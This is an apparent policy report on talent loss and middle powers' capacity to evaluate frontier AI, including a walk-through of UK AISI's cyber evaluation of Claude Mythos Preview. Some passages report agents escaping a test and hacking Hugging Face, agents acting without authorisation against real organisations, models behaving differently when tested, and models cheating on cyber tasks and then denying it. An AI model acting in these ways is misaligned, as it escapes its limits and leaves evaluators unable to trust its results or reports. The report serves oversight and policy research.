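# Talent Loss and Middle Powers' Capacity to Evaluate and Govern Frontier AI

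## What oversight of frontier AI requires of a government

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer research questions and work through long computer tasks with little help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as frontier while its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best.

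Most frontier models come from a few companies in the United States, and most of the rest come from China. South Korea's science ministry counted 59 "notable" models from the US in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a study by Brookings, a Washington think tank. "Notable" is a looser category than frontier, so the count probably overstates the position of countries behind the leaders. A middle power is a state or bloc other than the US and China with enough wealth or influence to shape AI policy, such as the UK, the EU, Canada, Japan or Australia. People in these places use the models every day, and their governments worry about the same dangers as the US government, but the developers' engineers, records and head offices are mostly abroad.

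Governments can find out whether a model is dangerous mainly through evaluations and audits. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might check whether a model can break into a simulated computer network, or form a red team, which looks for weaknesses by acting as an attacker would. An audit checks a developer's claims, records and procedures against a stated standard. Many evaluations require access only to the model, whereas an audit requires access to the company's documents and staff. A developer whose models do well on every evaluation could still fail an audit, for instance because it protects them poorly against theft.

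Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to do some of this work. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, describe them as specialised state-backed bodies that evaluate advanced models, do safety research and pass information between governments, companies and academics. They usually have no regulatory power. The UK opened the first in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute is not a regulator, will not declare any system safe and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

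### Why published test results are not enough

In 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave three reasons for governments to test frontier models, even though developers already test their own and publish many of the results. Outsiders could not verify companies' internal tests, developers followed no common standard of quality, and some tests involve national security and require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

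Developers also have a conflict of interest, because they judge whether a model is safe enough to release and they want to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Developers also know far more than they disclose. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers know which data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and that they have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use.

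There is some evidence that outside testing is useful. Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. However, nobody knows whether the developers would soon have found these problems themselves.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee then wrote to the AI minister to ask how confident the British government was that developers' own pre-release evaluations were robust (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A minister with no technical staff could answer only by asking the developers. Having such staff does not guarantee that accidents will be avoided, however. In a statement to Parliament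 three days after the letter, the minister named UK AISI itself among the organisations that had reported agents acting beyond their operators' intentions (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026).

The experts may not have to be civil servants. Brundage and colleagues would give much of the work to private auditors, partly to avoid depending on governments for technical skill and speed. But they also want a body to supervise the auditors, with government giving final approval to its standards, so somebody in government would still have to know what a good audit looks like.

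### Four jobs and the people who do them

Oversight requires a government to test models, audit developers, enforce rules, and negotiate with firms and other governments. These jobs call for different people, so a government that is good at one may be bad at another.

Testing requires machine-learning engineers, along with subject experts such as hackers and biologists who know what a dangerous answer looks like. In May 2026, for example, UK AISI reported that the best models could reliably finish longer and longer hacking tasks, and that since late 2024 the length they could manage had been doubling every five months. Narayan told Parliament that the newest models were well above that trend. To produce such a figure, evaluators have to build tasks of different lengths, run each model on them many times and decide what "reliably" means.

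Much of the skill in testing a model lies in elicitation, which means getting it to show its full ability through tools, prompts and repeated attempts. A tester who does this poorly gets a low score and may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes elicitation harder.

Auditing suits people more like accountants or security inspectors, provided they can also read technical evidence. For example, an auditor might check a company's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model, since some rules apply only above a certain threshold. The auditor would compare the statement with the company's records of how it allocated its computers, and would interview the engineers. Brundage and colleagues list the expertise an auditor needs as AI evaluation, safety,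 security and governance, and accept that a single organisation may have to bring in others to cover it all. They also grade audits on four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to the highest, where the auditor can rule out serious deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible, however good the staff.

Enforcement requires lawyers and investigators with enough technical knowledge to tell a full answer from an evasive one. Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them, and providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have extra duties. The European Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report by Bengio and colleagues. When a provider submits its documentation, an official has to read it, decide whether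 it satisfies the law and defend that decision if the provider objects.

Negotiating with AI developers requires officials who understand what a developer wants and what testers must have. The UK AI Security Institute negotiated a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which the institute describes as an expansion of an existing collaboration. It could not legally compel DeepMind to sign, so it had to make the partnership worthwhile for the company. The same officials may also have to negotiate with the US government, which can influence whom American firms work with.

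The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish between contributory expertise, which is the ability to do technical work, and interactional expertise, which is the ability to talk credibly with those who do it. Negotiators and enforcement lawyers can do much of their work with interactional expertise, but testers need contributory expertise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies the distinction to AI regulation. It argues that regulators now rely on interactional expertise, which starts to become inadequate as systems become harder to understand. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how far any particular regulator has fallen behind.

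### What the jobs draw on

All four jobs need the same four inputs: people, access, legal power and computing. In its own description from mid-2026, the UK's well-supplied AI Security Institute listed more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion, and access to leading models before their release, but it did not list legal power.

Anyone can test a public chatbot through an ordinary account, but testing a model before release or seeing the company's internal records requires the developer's permission or a law. A government that lacks this access can partly make up for it by studying open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.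 At least for cyber skills, a government with good staff and enough computers could therefore study roughly where the frontier stood half a year ago, but it would miss the newest models, where surprises are most likely.

Legal power covers the right to demand information, inspect, fine and stop a release. Computing is the least discussed of the four requirements. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that a government with substantial public computing can support independent testing directly, while one that relies on imported chips and foreign cloud companies is more constrained. The paper also warns against treating all large machines as equivalent, since a scientific supercomputer may be poorly suited to AI work or closed to outside researchers.

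A shortage of one input can waste the others. Bengio and colleagues note that red teams often miss flaws when they have limited access or resources, so a clean result from a team with poor access is weak evidence that the model has no flaws.

### Expertise without power, and power without expertise

A government can easily have expertise without legal power, or legal power without expertise, because it acquires them in different ways. A minister can hire researchers within months, whereas a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

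| | Little legal power over developers | Strong legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Deep technical expertise** | Can find a danger, but must persuade the developer to act | Can demand a model, test it and order changes |
| **Little technical expertise** | Depends on what developers choose to share | Can demand evidence, but may be unable to judge it |

The UK belongs in the top-left box because it has an internationally recognised testing institute but, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), no legislative framework for frontier AI. The EU belongs on the right, provisionally in the lower box, because its AI Act binds developers but depends in practice on what Prabhakar and colleagues call "adequate institutional capacity".

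Giving a whole country a single position in such a table can hide differences between its institutions. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes many British regulators as short of resources, powers and technical AI expertise, which would put them in the bottom left, below UK AISI.

Britain's position may also change. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower measure for learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with the detail left to later legislation. The two accounts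 differ too much to justify reclassifying the UK yet.

### The claim and its rival

The claim to test is that the concentration of expertise in US firms leaves other governments unable to oversee AI. It depends on three premises. The first is that most people who know how to build and test frontier models work for a few American companies. The second is that oversight needs some of those people, or others as good, and the third is that other governments cannot hire, train or borrow enough of them. If all three are true, those governments cannot do the four jobs properly, whatever their laws permit. But any of the three could be false. For example, the expertise might be more widely spread than it looks, or a small team might be enough.

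Bengio and colleagues observe that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the UK cannot manage AI safety unless the government assembles the right skills.

The main alternative view is that access and legal power limit governments more than talent does. On this view, a government can find enough good people but cannot give them the access or powers they need. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives the best recent example. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and access returned after 17 days. More British researchers would have made no difference. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list of ten gaps in the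 UK's framework also gives this view some support, because most of the gaps concern missing powers, duties or protections, and none is a shortage of specialists. However, one of the ten is the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims, and closing that gap would require many specialists.

A government also cannot secure access simply by passing a law. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected mandatory independent testing in December 2026, arguing that a law passed by Britain alone could restrict the country's access to technology developed overseas. If he is right, a middle power that requires testing may lose some of its access to foreign technology. If he is wrong, his warning still gives the government a reason to delay, which suits the developers.

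British MPs raised both concerns well before these disputes. In a May 2024 statement carried by Wired-Gov, a Commons committee wanted ministers to name developers who failed to submit models for testing. It also feared that regulators were under-resourced compared with the companies.

If a shortage of skilled people limits oversight more than a lack of access or legal powers, a government that gains full access and strong powers will still run shallow tests and lose arguments with developers' engineers. If access and legal powers are the tighter limit, a well-staffed institute will do good work until a company or a foreign government stops cooperating. The main constraint may also differ between testing and enforcement.

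## Measuring how much expertise US firms hold

People discussing American dominance in AI often cite figures on "brain drain", but they use the phrase for three different losses. A researcher may emigrate, or stay at home and join a lab owned by an American company. An independent expert may also come to depend on a company's money, models or computers without changing jobs. Most available statistics cover only emigration.

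Suppose a machine-learning professor leaves a London university for Google DeepMind, a lab founded as a British company and owned by Google since 2014. The professor still works in London, so migration data don't show the loss, but employer data do if they record who owns each employer.

| What happens | Migration data | Data on employers and their owners |
|---|---|---|
| The professor moves to California to join a US lab | Loss | Loss |
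| The professor joins Google DeepMind in London | No loss | Loss |
| The professor stays at the university but relies on a US firm for money, models or computing | No loss | No loss |

For the British government, losing the professor to DeepMind is less serious than losing them to a job in California. UK AISI could hire them later without arranging a visa, and by then they would know things about frontier models that they could not have learned at a university. Until then, however, the professor works on Google's priorities, has to keep its information confidential and cannot credibly act as an independent judge of its models.

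Dependence is the hardest of the three losses to measure, but there are some signs of it. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises research that linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the US to Census Bureau records of their jobs and pay. After 2017, a growing share of AI academics' income came from second jobs. Academics also increasingly study models whose inner workings they cannot examine. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models from 2025, and the developers of 80 of them released no training code. Companies most often released models through an interface that they control and can withdraw. This does not prove that academics have softened their conclusions to please a company, but a government that asks them for independent advice should know who funds their experiments.

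### Where AI researchers work

The longest-running count of top researchers tracks people who publish at NeurIPS, a large annual AI conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, began the series with the 2019 conference. Its staff drew 175 papers at random and looked up where the 675 authors had studied and where they worked. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 59% were at US institutions, 11% at Chinese ones and 10% at European ones. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the United States was still the leading destination in 2022.

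The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, extends the series to the 2025 conference. It covers more than 10,000 authors, of whom 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports a separate analysis by The Economist, which put China's share of top researchers at about 37%. By the Carnegie count, most top AI researchers do not work in the United States, let alone for a few companies there.

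The meaning of NeurIPS authorship as a measure of expertise has changed over time. MacroPolo took NeurIPS authors to represent roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, and had a narrower category for the top 2%. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls all NeurIPS authors elite and compares them to Navy SEALs. NeurIPS had 25,677 authors in 2025 and four times as many papers as in 2019. Because the conference has grown so much, the number of authors at US institutions has probably risen even though their share has fallen.

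It is also unclear how the series treats someone like the London professor. Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up covered researchers at institutions headquartered in the United States, wherever the researchers worked. The 2025 edition keeps the earlier methodology. If that includes the headquarters rule, DeepMind's London staff count towards the American 34%, and the share of authors who work in the United States is lower still.

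Counting conference authors has one main weakness, which is that it misses people who have stopped publishing. In research summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, academics who moved permanently to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year afterwards. Engineers who keep training runs going on thousands of chips may never publish, and nor may testers who report only to their company's safety team. So the people who know most about unreleased models are the least likely to appear in the data. Google was the top institution in the NeurIPS series in 2022, but Peking University had replaced it by 2025. Part of that change reflects China's growth, but part could be due to American companies publishing less of their work.

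Two other counts are broader. For its AI Index, Stanford HAI used data from Zeki, a company that identifies AI authors and inventors by their visible output, such as research papers, datasets and new models. The index lists 220,520 of them in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany, 34,370 in the UK and 31,450 in Canada. China is not included. The American figure is about 42% of the total for the 21 countries listed. Canada has more of them per capita than the United States, and Switzerland and Singapore have the most.

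*Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026), a study for the Berlin think tank interface, counts workers rather than authors. It used a language model to sort public professional profiles into three tiers. The top tier covers anyone whose job involves developing, applying or researching deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. The United States has the most people in this tier, but its lead is narrowing. Germany comes fourth, with over 17,000. Euronews (2026) reports that the UK is the third-largest market in interface's data. China is again missing, because few Chinese workers use the websites that supply the profiles.

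This method finds people who never publish, an advantage over NeurIPS data. But its top tier includes people who adapt image-recognition models for car factories, for example, and they may have little specialist knowledge of frontier models. The British total also combines people at universities, British companies and American companies, so it cannot show how much of the country's expertise American firms control.

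### Who is moving

Stanford HAI's AI Index also reports the net flow of AI authors and inventors across borders. In 2025 the twelve-month average was +26.0 for the United States, +5.2 for the UK, −2.4 for Germany and −7.1 for Canada. The US figure had peaked at 324.6 in 2022. If the underlying counts are monthly, as the label suggests, Canada lost about 85 people over the year, from a pool of more than 31,000, and the UK gained about 62. These figures give little support to the idea that middle powers are currently losing large numbers of AI researchers to emigration. However, they could hide a loss of expertise, because a country that loses five people who have trained frontier models and gains ten recent graduates has a positive net flow.

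Interface's data show a similar pattern. Pal and colleagues found that more AI workers are now moving from the United States to Europe than the other way, for the first time in the period they cover. They suggest that American visa policy may be one reason, including a new $100,000 fee for the main skilled-worker visa.

Some of interface's other results are hard to believe. According to Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out*, the number of AI researchers and engineers grew by 65% in Germany and 117% in Italy, and fell by 45% in France, in one year. In the AI Index, France's net flow in 2025 was almost zero, and Germany had a small net loss. The two datasets cover different people, and a workforce can grow through graduation as well as migration, but it would be strange if France lost nearly half its AI researchers and the AI Index showed no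 sign of it. The sorting method may explain some of these changes. In a test on 100 profiles, the language model put people in the correct tier 80% of the time. That is good enough for a rough picture of a country, but small changes in how people describe their jobs could move thousands of people between tiers.

Kiorri (2026), in *The AI brain drain*, takes the more familiar view that many of Europe's best researchers, engineers and founders leave, mostly for the United States, the UK or the Gulf. The NeurIPS series supports this. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace puts Europe's retention rate at 60%, against 69% for China, 77% for South Korea and 89% for the United States. About two in five NeurIPS authors who took their first degree in Europe therefore now work elsewhere. Europe could easily be gaining AI workers overall while losing many of its strongest researchers, who matter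 more for testing frontier models.

There is less evidence on Canada. According to the AI Index, Canada attracted many AI researchers around 2020 but has since begun to lose slightly more than it gains. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) found that international moves by people with PhDs fell by 19% in a year, and that English-speaking destinations lost ground to continental Europe. These findings are consistent with Canada's decline, though they cover far more than AI.

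Surveys can mislead middle powers that hope to recruit unhappy researchers from the US, because people who consider leaving may not leave. Bruegel's *How much research talent could Europe grab from the US?* cites a Nature poll in which three quarters of US respondents, from all the sciences, were considering leaving the country. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who were then at US institutions. Despite years of visa trouble and suspicion of espionage, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

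In their follow-up, 41 of the 87 who stayed worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdocs. More than half of the company employees were at seven large technology firms, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. The study tracked individuals through their profiles and websites, so it could include people who had stopped publishing, yet slightly more than half of this very strong group were in academia.

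### Why frontier skills gather in a few firms

Many more AI researchers have moved from universities to companies than have recently moved across borders. The best-known evidence is in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023). Its main figures, as reported in beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*, are that almost 70% of new AI PhDs joined companies in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and that companies' hiring of university faculty had risen eightfold since 2006.

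The Census research covers the whole profession, not just new graduates. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that 68% of AI researchers in the US worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. Most recent movers to industry were young researchers who joined large, established companies. These figures predate ChatGPT, so they probably understate the present share. The only evidence for 2025 is indirect. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models in the AI Index, and universities working alone produced one.

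Pay is the most obvious reason AI researchers leave universities for industry. In 2001, the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about twice as much as the top 1% in universities. By the end of the period, they earned about five times as much ($1.94 million against $392,000, in 2015 dollars). Most people who moved gained less than this gap suggests. On average, their earnings rose by 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia.

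The highest offers have since far exceeded these figures. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026) describes a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher, who had cofounded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. One year of that package would equal well over half of UK AISI's annual budget. However, government testing teams usually compete for experienced engineers and evaluators rather than researchers who attract such offers. Neither the Meta offer nor the Census figures show what these engineers and evaluators now earn at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

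Researchers who want to study the largest models may join a company even at a modest salary, because companies have more computing power. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Schneier on Security. No university has anything comparable. According to beSpacific, Ahmed said that many academics had abandoned lines of research because "they simply don’t have the compute or the engineering talent". Thompson told MIT Sloan that companies were pricing academics out of deep learning. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* adds that companies also have better access to data.

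People gain practical knowledge of frontier models only by working on them. They can learn from a textbook how to train a model, but not how a particular company noticed that a training run costing tens of millions of dollars was going wrong, or which of its safety tests the staff privately distrust. Companies used to publish more of this knowledge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of their largest models. OpenAI and Google produced 31 of the 95 notable models of 2025, while the UK, France and Canada had one each in the country tally. There are few places outside the United States and China where anyone could learn to build a frontier model.

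This applies less to testing models than to building them. An evaluator can practise on public models and examine the internals of open-weight ones. Evaluators inside a company also see earlier versions of its models, internal records and the results of failed safeguards. But an outsider who has tested twenty models from six companies may well be better at elicitation than an insider who has tested only one company's. The data on AI researchers cannot settle this because they do not distinguish people who build models from people who test them.

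### Expertise outside the American head offices

The foreign offices of US labs complicate the claim that American firms hold the expertise. The AI Index credits DeepMind's models to Google, which owns the lab, but many of DeepMind's staff are in London, where they teach, supervise students and change jobs. If British academics had to move to California to learn about frontier models, fewer would learn about them and fewer would come back. A local office also puts staff and premises under British jurisdiction, which would matter if Parliament passed a law requiring companies to answer questions.

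Even with the office, the company decides whether to share a model with the British government, and Washington can influence that decision, as the 17-day interruption in September 2026 showed.

Strong universities are better evidence against the claim, because governments can recruit from them or fund them directly. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, South Korea's KAIST is now the third-largest producer of top AI researchers, and two Singaporean universities are in the top twenty. The evidence from Europe is weaker. ETH Zurich and Oxford both dropped out of the ranking, though a university can drop out without getting worse if Chinese universities grow fast enough. In the AI Index, just over half of the UK's AI authors and inventors have PhDs, the highest share of any country listed. These people could learn to evaluate frontier models, but most have not yet done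 so.

Some independent evaluators already operate outside the United States. Apollo Research, for example, started in London in 2023 as a non-profit that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Such organisations weaken the claim that only the labs can test their own models. But they are small, and they need the labs' permission to test models before release, which puts them at risk of the dependence described above.

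### The missing count of evaluators

A government that wants to test frontier models needs to know how many people can do this, where they live and who employs them. None of the studies above counts these people separately. The most common specialisms in the AI Index include healthcare, computer vision and software engineering, while Interface's top tier groups together everyone who works with deep learning. Both leave out many of the hackers and biologists a testing team needs, since these people may never have published on AI or had an AI job. For tests that rely on governments' secret knowledge, American firms rather than governments lack expertise.

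The best available figure is UK AISI's technical staff of more than 100, or about one for every 340 of the UK's 34,370 AI authors and inventors. A German institute of the same size would need fewer than 1% of the country's AI researchers and engineers. An overall shortage of AI researchers therefore cannot explain why a large middle power has no testing team. If there is a shortage, it is of people with particular skills, or of people willing to work for a government on the terms it offers.

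National statistics would change very little if a testing team began to fail. If ten of UK AISI's technical staff left for OpenAI in San Francisco, the institute could lose up to a tenth of its testers, and perhaps everyone who understood one type of test, but the national count would fall by only 0.03%. The count would not change at all if they left for an American company's London office instead.

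A useful count would follow individuals, as Sheehan and Zhuang did. They started with 100 names and used public sources to check each person's employer six years later. Researchers could do the same for the few hundred people who sign evaluation reports, recording each person's country, employer, employer's owner and whether they have tested a model before its release. This would take much less work than sorting 1.6 million professional profiles, and it would show whether governments are gaining or losing testers.

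## What one model evaluation takes in steps, people and money

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws around the world. UK AISI had access and published its own results on the model's hacking ability six days later, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

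The six-day figure understates the work involved, because UK AISI had been testing AI on cyber tasks since 2023 and already had the tests, software and people. A government starting from nothing would have to choose a risk, define the threat, build a test, obtain model access and computing power, elicit the model's abilities, compare the model with humans, interpret the results and report them. These steps need different specialists, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result.

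### Choosing a risk and building a test

No team can test every model for every danger. According to UK AISI's review of its first year, it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models. Its tests covered cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. Choosing between risks requires people who know what threats a country faces, such as intelligence analysts. Without them, a team may choose the risks that are easiest to test.

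The team then defines the threat by deciding who might do harm, what they would already have and how a model would help them. This takes someone who knows the crime or the science, such as a professional hacker or a biologist. A team without a biologist might give a model a biology exam and take a high mark as a sign of danger, although a model that passes an exam may not be able to help someone in a laboratory.

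For Mythos, the main threat was an attacker who already had access to a company's network and wanted to take it over. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack chains many together, so AISI also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover.

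Building a range takes security engineers to design the network, software engineers to make it run the same way every time, and someone to check that the task can be solved as intended. In July 2026, UK AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across seven models. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Agents in ten runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The investigation found that this caused no real-world harm. The faulty instructions were only part of the cause, since some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions.

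UK AISI's first set of tests took thousands of hours to build, and tests go out of date quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut that estimate to 4.7 months (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). At the faster rate, a team preparing to test models a year from now needs tasks almost six times as long as today's.

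Harder tests also need more people. "The Last Ones" has no defenders trying to stop the attack. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests now need defenders because simpler settings have become too easy for models. Such tests cost much more to build, and their results depend on the defenders' skill, so a government would have to hire good defenders as well as good attackers.

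### Running the model

The developer has to provide the model and, for some tests, much more. UK AISI relied on non-public tools and details of how the safeguards worked for its work on the safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI models. The evaluation team needs someone to ask for these things who knows enough to notice when something important is missing.

The team also needs infrastructure engineers to give the model somewhere safe to run. In the July tests, UK AISI allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. Nobody was watching the runs with purpose-built tools, but the security team's general monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. UK AISI says that the risk of open internet access had been acceptable with earlier models and that it did not reassess the risk quickly enough.

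Elicitation comes next, and a common mistake is to set the token budget too low. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the evaluator limits how many it may use in each attempt. A model that runs out fails the task, even if it would have succeeded with more.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues from UK AISI and academia gave models far larger token budgets than published tests usually allow, and let them submit repeated answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, increasing the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.9 percentage points. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, increasing it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, nearly doubling an already large budget added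 only 0.3 points.

Someone therefore has to know which tests are worth the money. On the capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while newer ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. A team that kept last year's budget could therefore underestimate this year's models by more than it underestimated last year's.

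UK AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at "The Last Ones", and the model's performance was still rising at that limit. Its published score is therefore a lower bound, and an attacker who spent more on tokens might get better results.

### Comparing, interpreting and reporting

A score is hard to understand without a human comparison. UK AISI estimates that "The Last Ones" would take a human about 20 hours. Someone has to know the work well enough to make such an estimate, or to recruit experts and time them. Timing is better evidence, but timing ten experts for 20 hours each would take 200 hours of skilled work for a single test.

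Errors in these estimates affect the trends reported to ministers. If the range really takes 40 hours, a model that completes it is one doubling further ahead, or about five months of progress at the February rate. If every estimate is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct, but the team will misjudge what models can do today.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

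Interpreting these numbers takes a statistician and a security expert. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts in a later round of testing. McFadyen and colleagues explain that this was a newer version of the model. The newer version may have been better, but two equally able models could easily differ by this much through luck.

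The security expert is needed to explain failures, because the score alone doesn't show why a model failed. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the result was little evidence of whether it could attack the industrial equipment used in power stations and factories. The newer version completed the simulation in three of ten attempts.

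Successes need checking too. UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An automatic scorer that looks only for the flag will count a cheat as a success, so somebody has to examine how the model got the flag.

Finally, the team has to tell developers, ministers and the public what it found, without helping attackers. UK AISI's red team has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It recently got past the safeguards of a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. The team shares such findings with the model's developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. The institute keeps much of its research private.

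In its public report on Mythos Preview, UK AISI said the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that AISI could not say whether well-defended ones were at risk. Someone who did not understand the test could easily have told ministers that the model could break into any company.

### How UK AISI divides the work

UK AISI organises much of its staff around types of risk. Its blog labels many posts by team, with separate labels for chemical and biological risks, human influence, engineering, the red team and model transparency. The institute has employed a mix of professions since its early days. In 2024 it put an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience in charge of its work on societal impacts, supported by researchers, engineers and social scientists.

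AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a standing job advertisement, describes three groups in the red team. The misuse group tests whether safeguards stop people from using a model to do harm. The alignment group looks for models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging research. The control group tests the measures developers use to contain a model that behaves badly.

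AISI also distinguishes scientists from engineers in *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advertisement for its model transparency team. Scientists propose and design experiments, analyse the results and write them up. Engineers build the software that runs the experiments and makes them faster. Candidates may fall anywhere between the two, which is sensible because a scientist who cannot write code would have to wait for an engineer before trying anything.

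This division makes the institute less flexible than its headcount suggests. A biologist cannot take over a network attack simulation when the security engineers are busy.

### What a new team can borrow

Other governments can build their evaluations on Inspect, a free, open-source framework for testing models that UK AISI released in spring 2024. An evaluator uses it to define a task, give the model tools, run many attempts, score them and keep a detailed log. Because the same test can run on models from different companies, the results are easier to compare.

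A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests. According to UK AISI, Apollo Research abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, saying that Inspect had features Apollo would have needed months to build. METR, an American organisation that evaluates models, has built its own testing platform on Inspect, and other government institutions also use Inspect. UK AISI chose these examples to promote its own product, but Apollo probably gave up its own framework because Inspect was better.

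In June 2026 the institute also published an *Engineering Playbook*, which describes its system in five layers. One is Inspect, and the others isolate a model while it runs, control and record calls to developers' systems, give researchers a place to work, and run the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. In July an international network of AI institutes completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

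These tools mostly save engineering time. A small team could probably run a respectable set of public tests within weeks. It would still need its own experts to define threats and interpret results, and some private tests, since developers can train their models on public ones. Using another institute's software also copies its mistakes, so someone on the new team has to understand the code.

### An illustrative staffing calculation

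Suppose a government tests twelve releases a year in four risk areas, and each area takes four people two weeks per release. That makes 12 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 384 person-weeks. If each person works 40 weeks a year, the government needs about ten full-time testers, not counting staff for research, tool building or security.

There is some evidence for changing these assumptions:

- **Releases.** McFadyen and colleagues list twelve models from OpenAI and Anthropic alone, released between April 2025 and April 2026. Adding Google and the Chinese developers could plausibly double the number, though a team might skip minor updates.
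- **Risk areas.** UK AISI's own list from 2024 has five.
- **People.** The New York Times watched four experts trying to get past one chatbot's safeguards. This is a single observation, but it fits the assumption.
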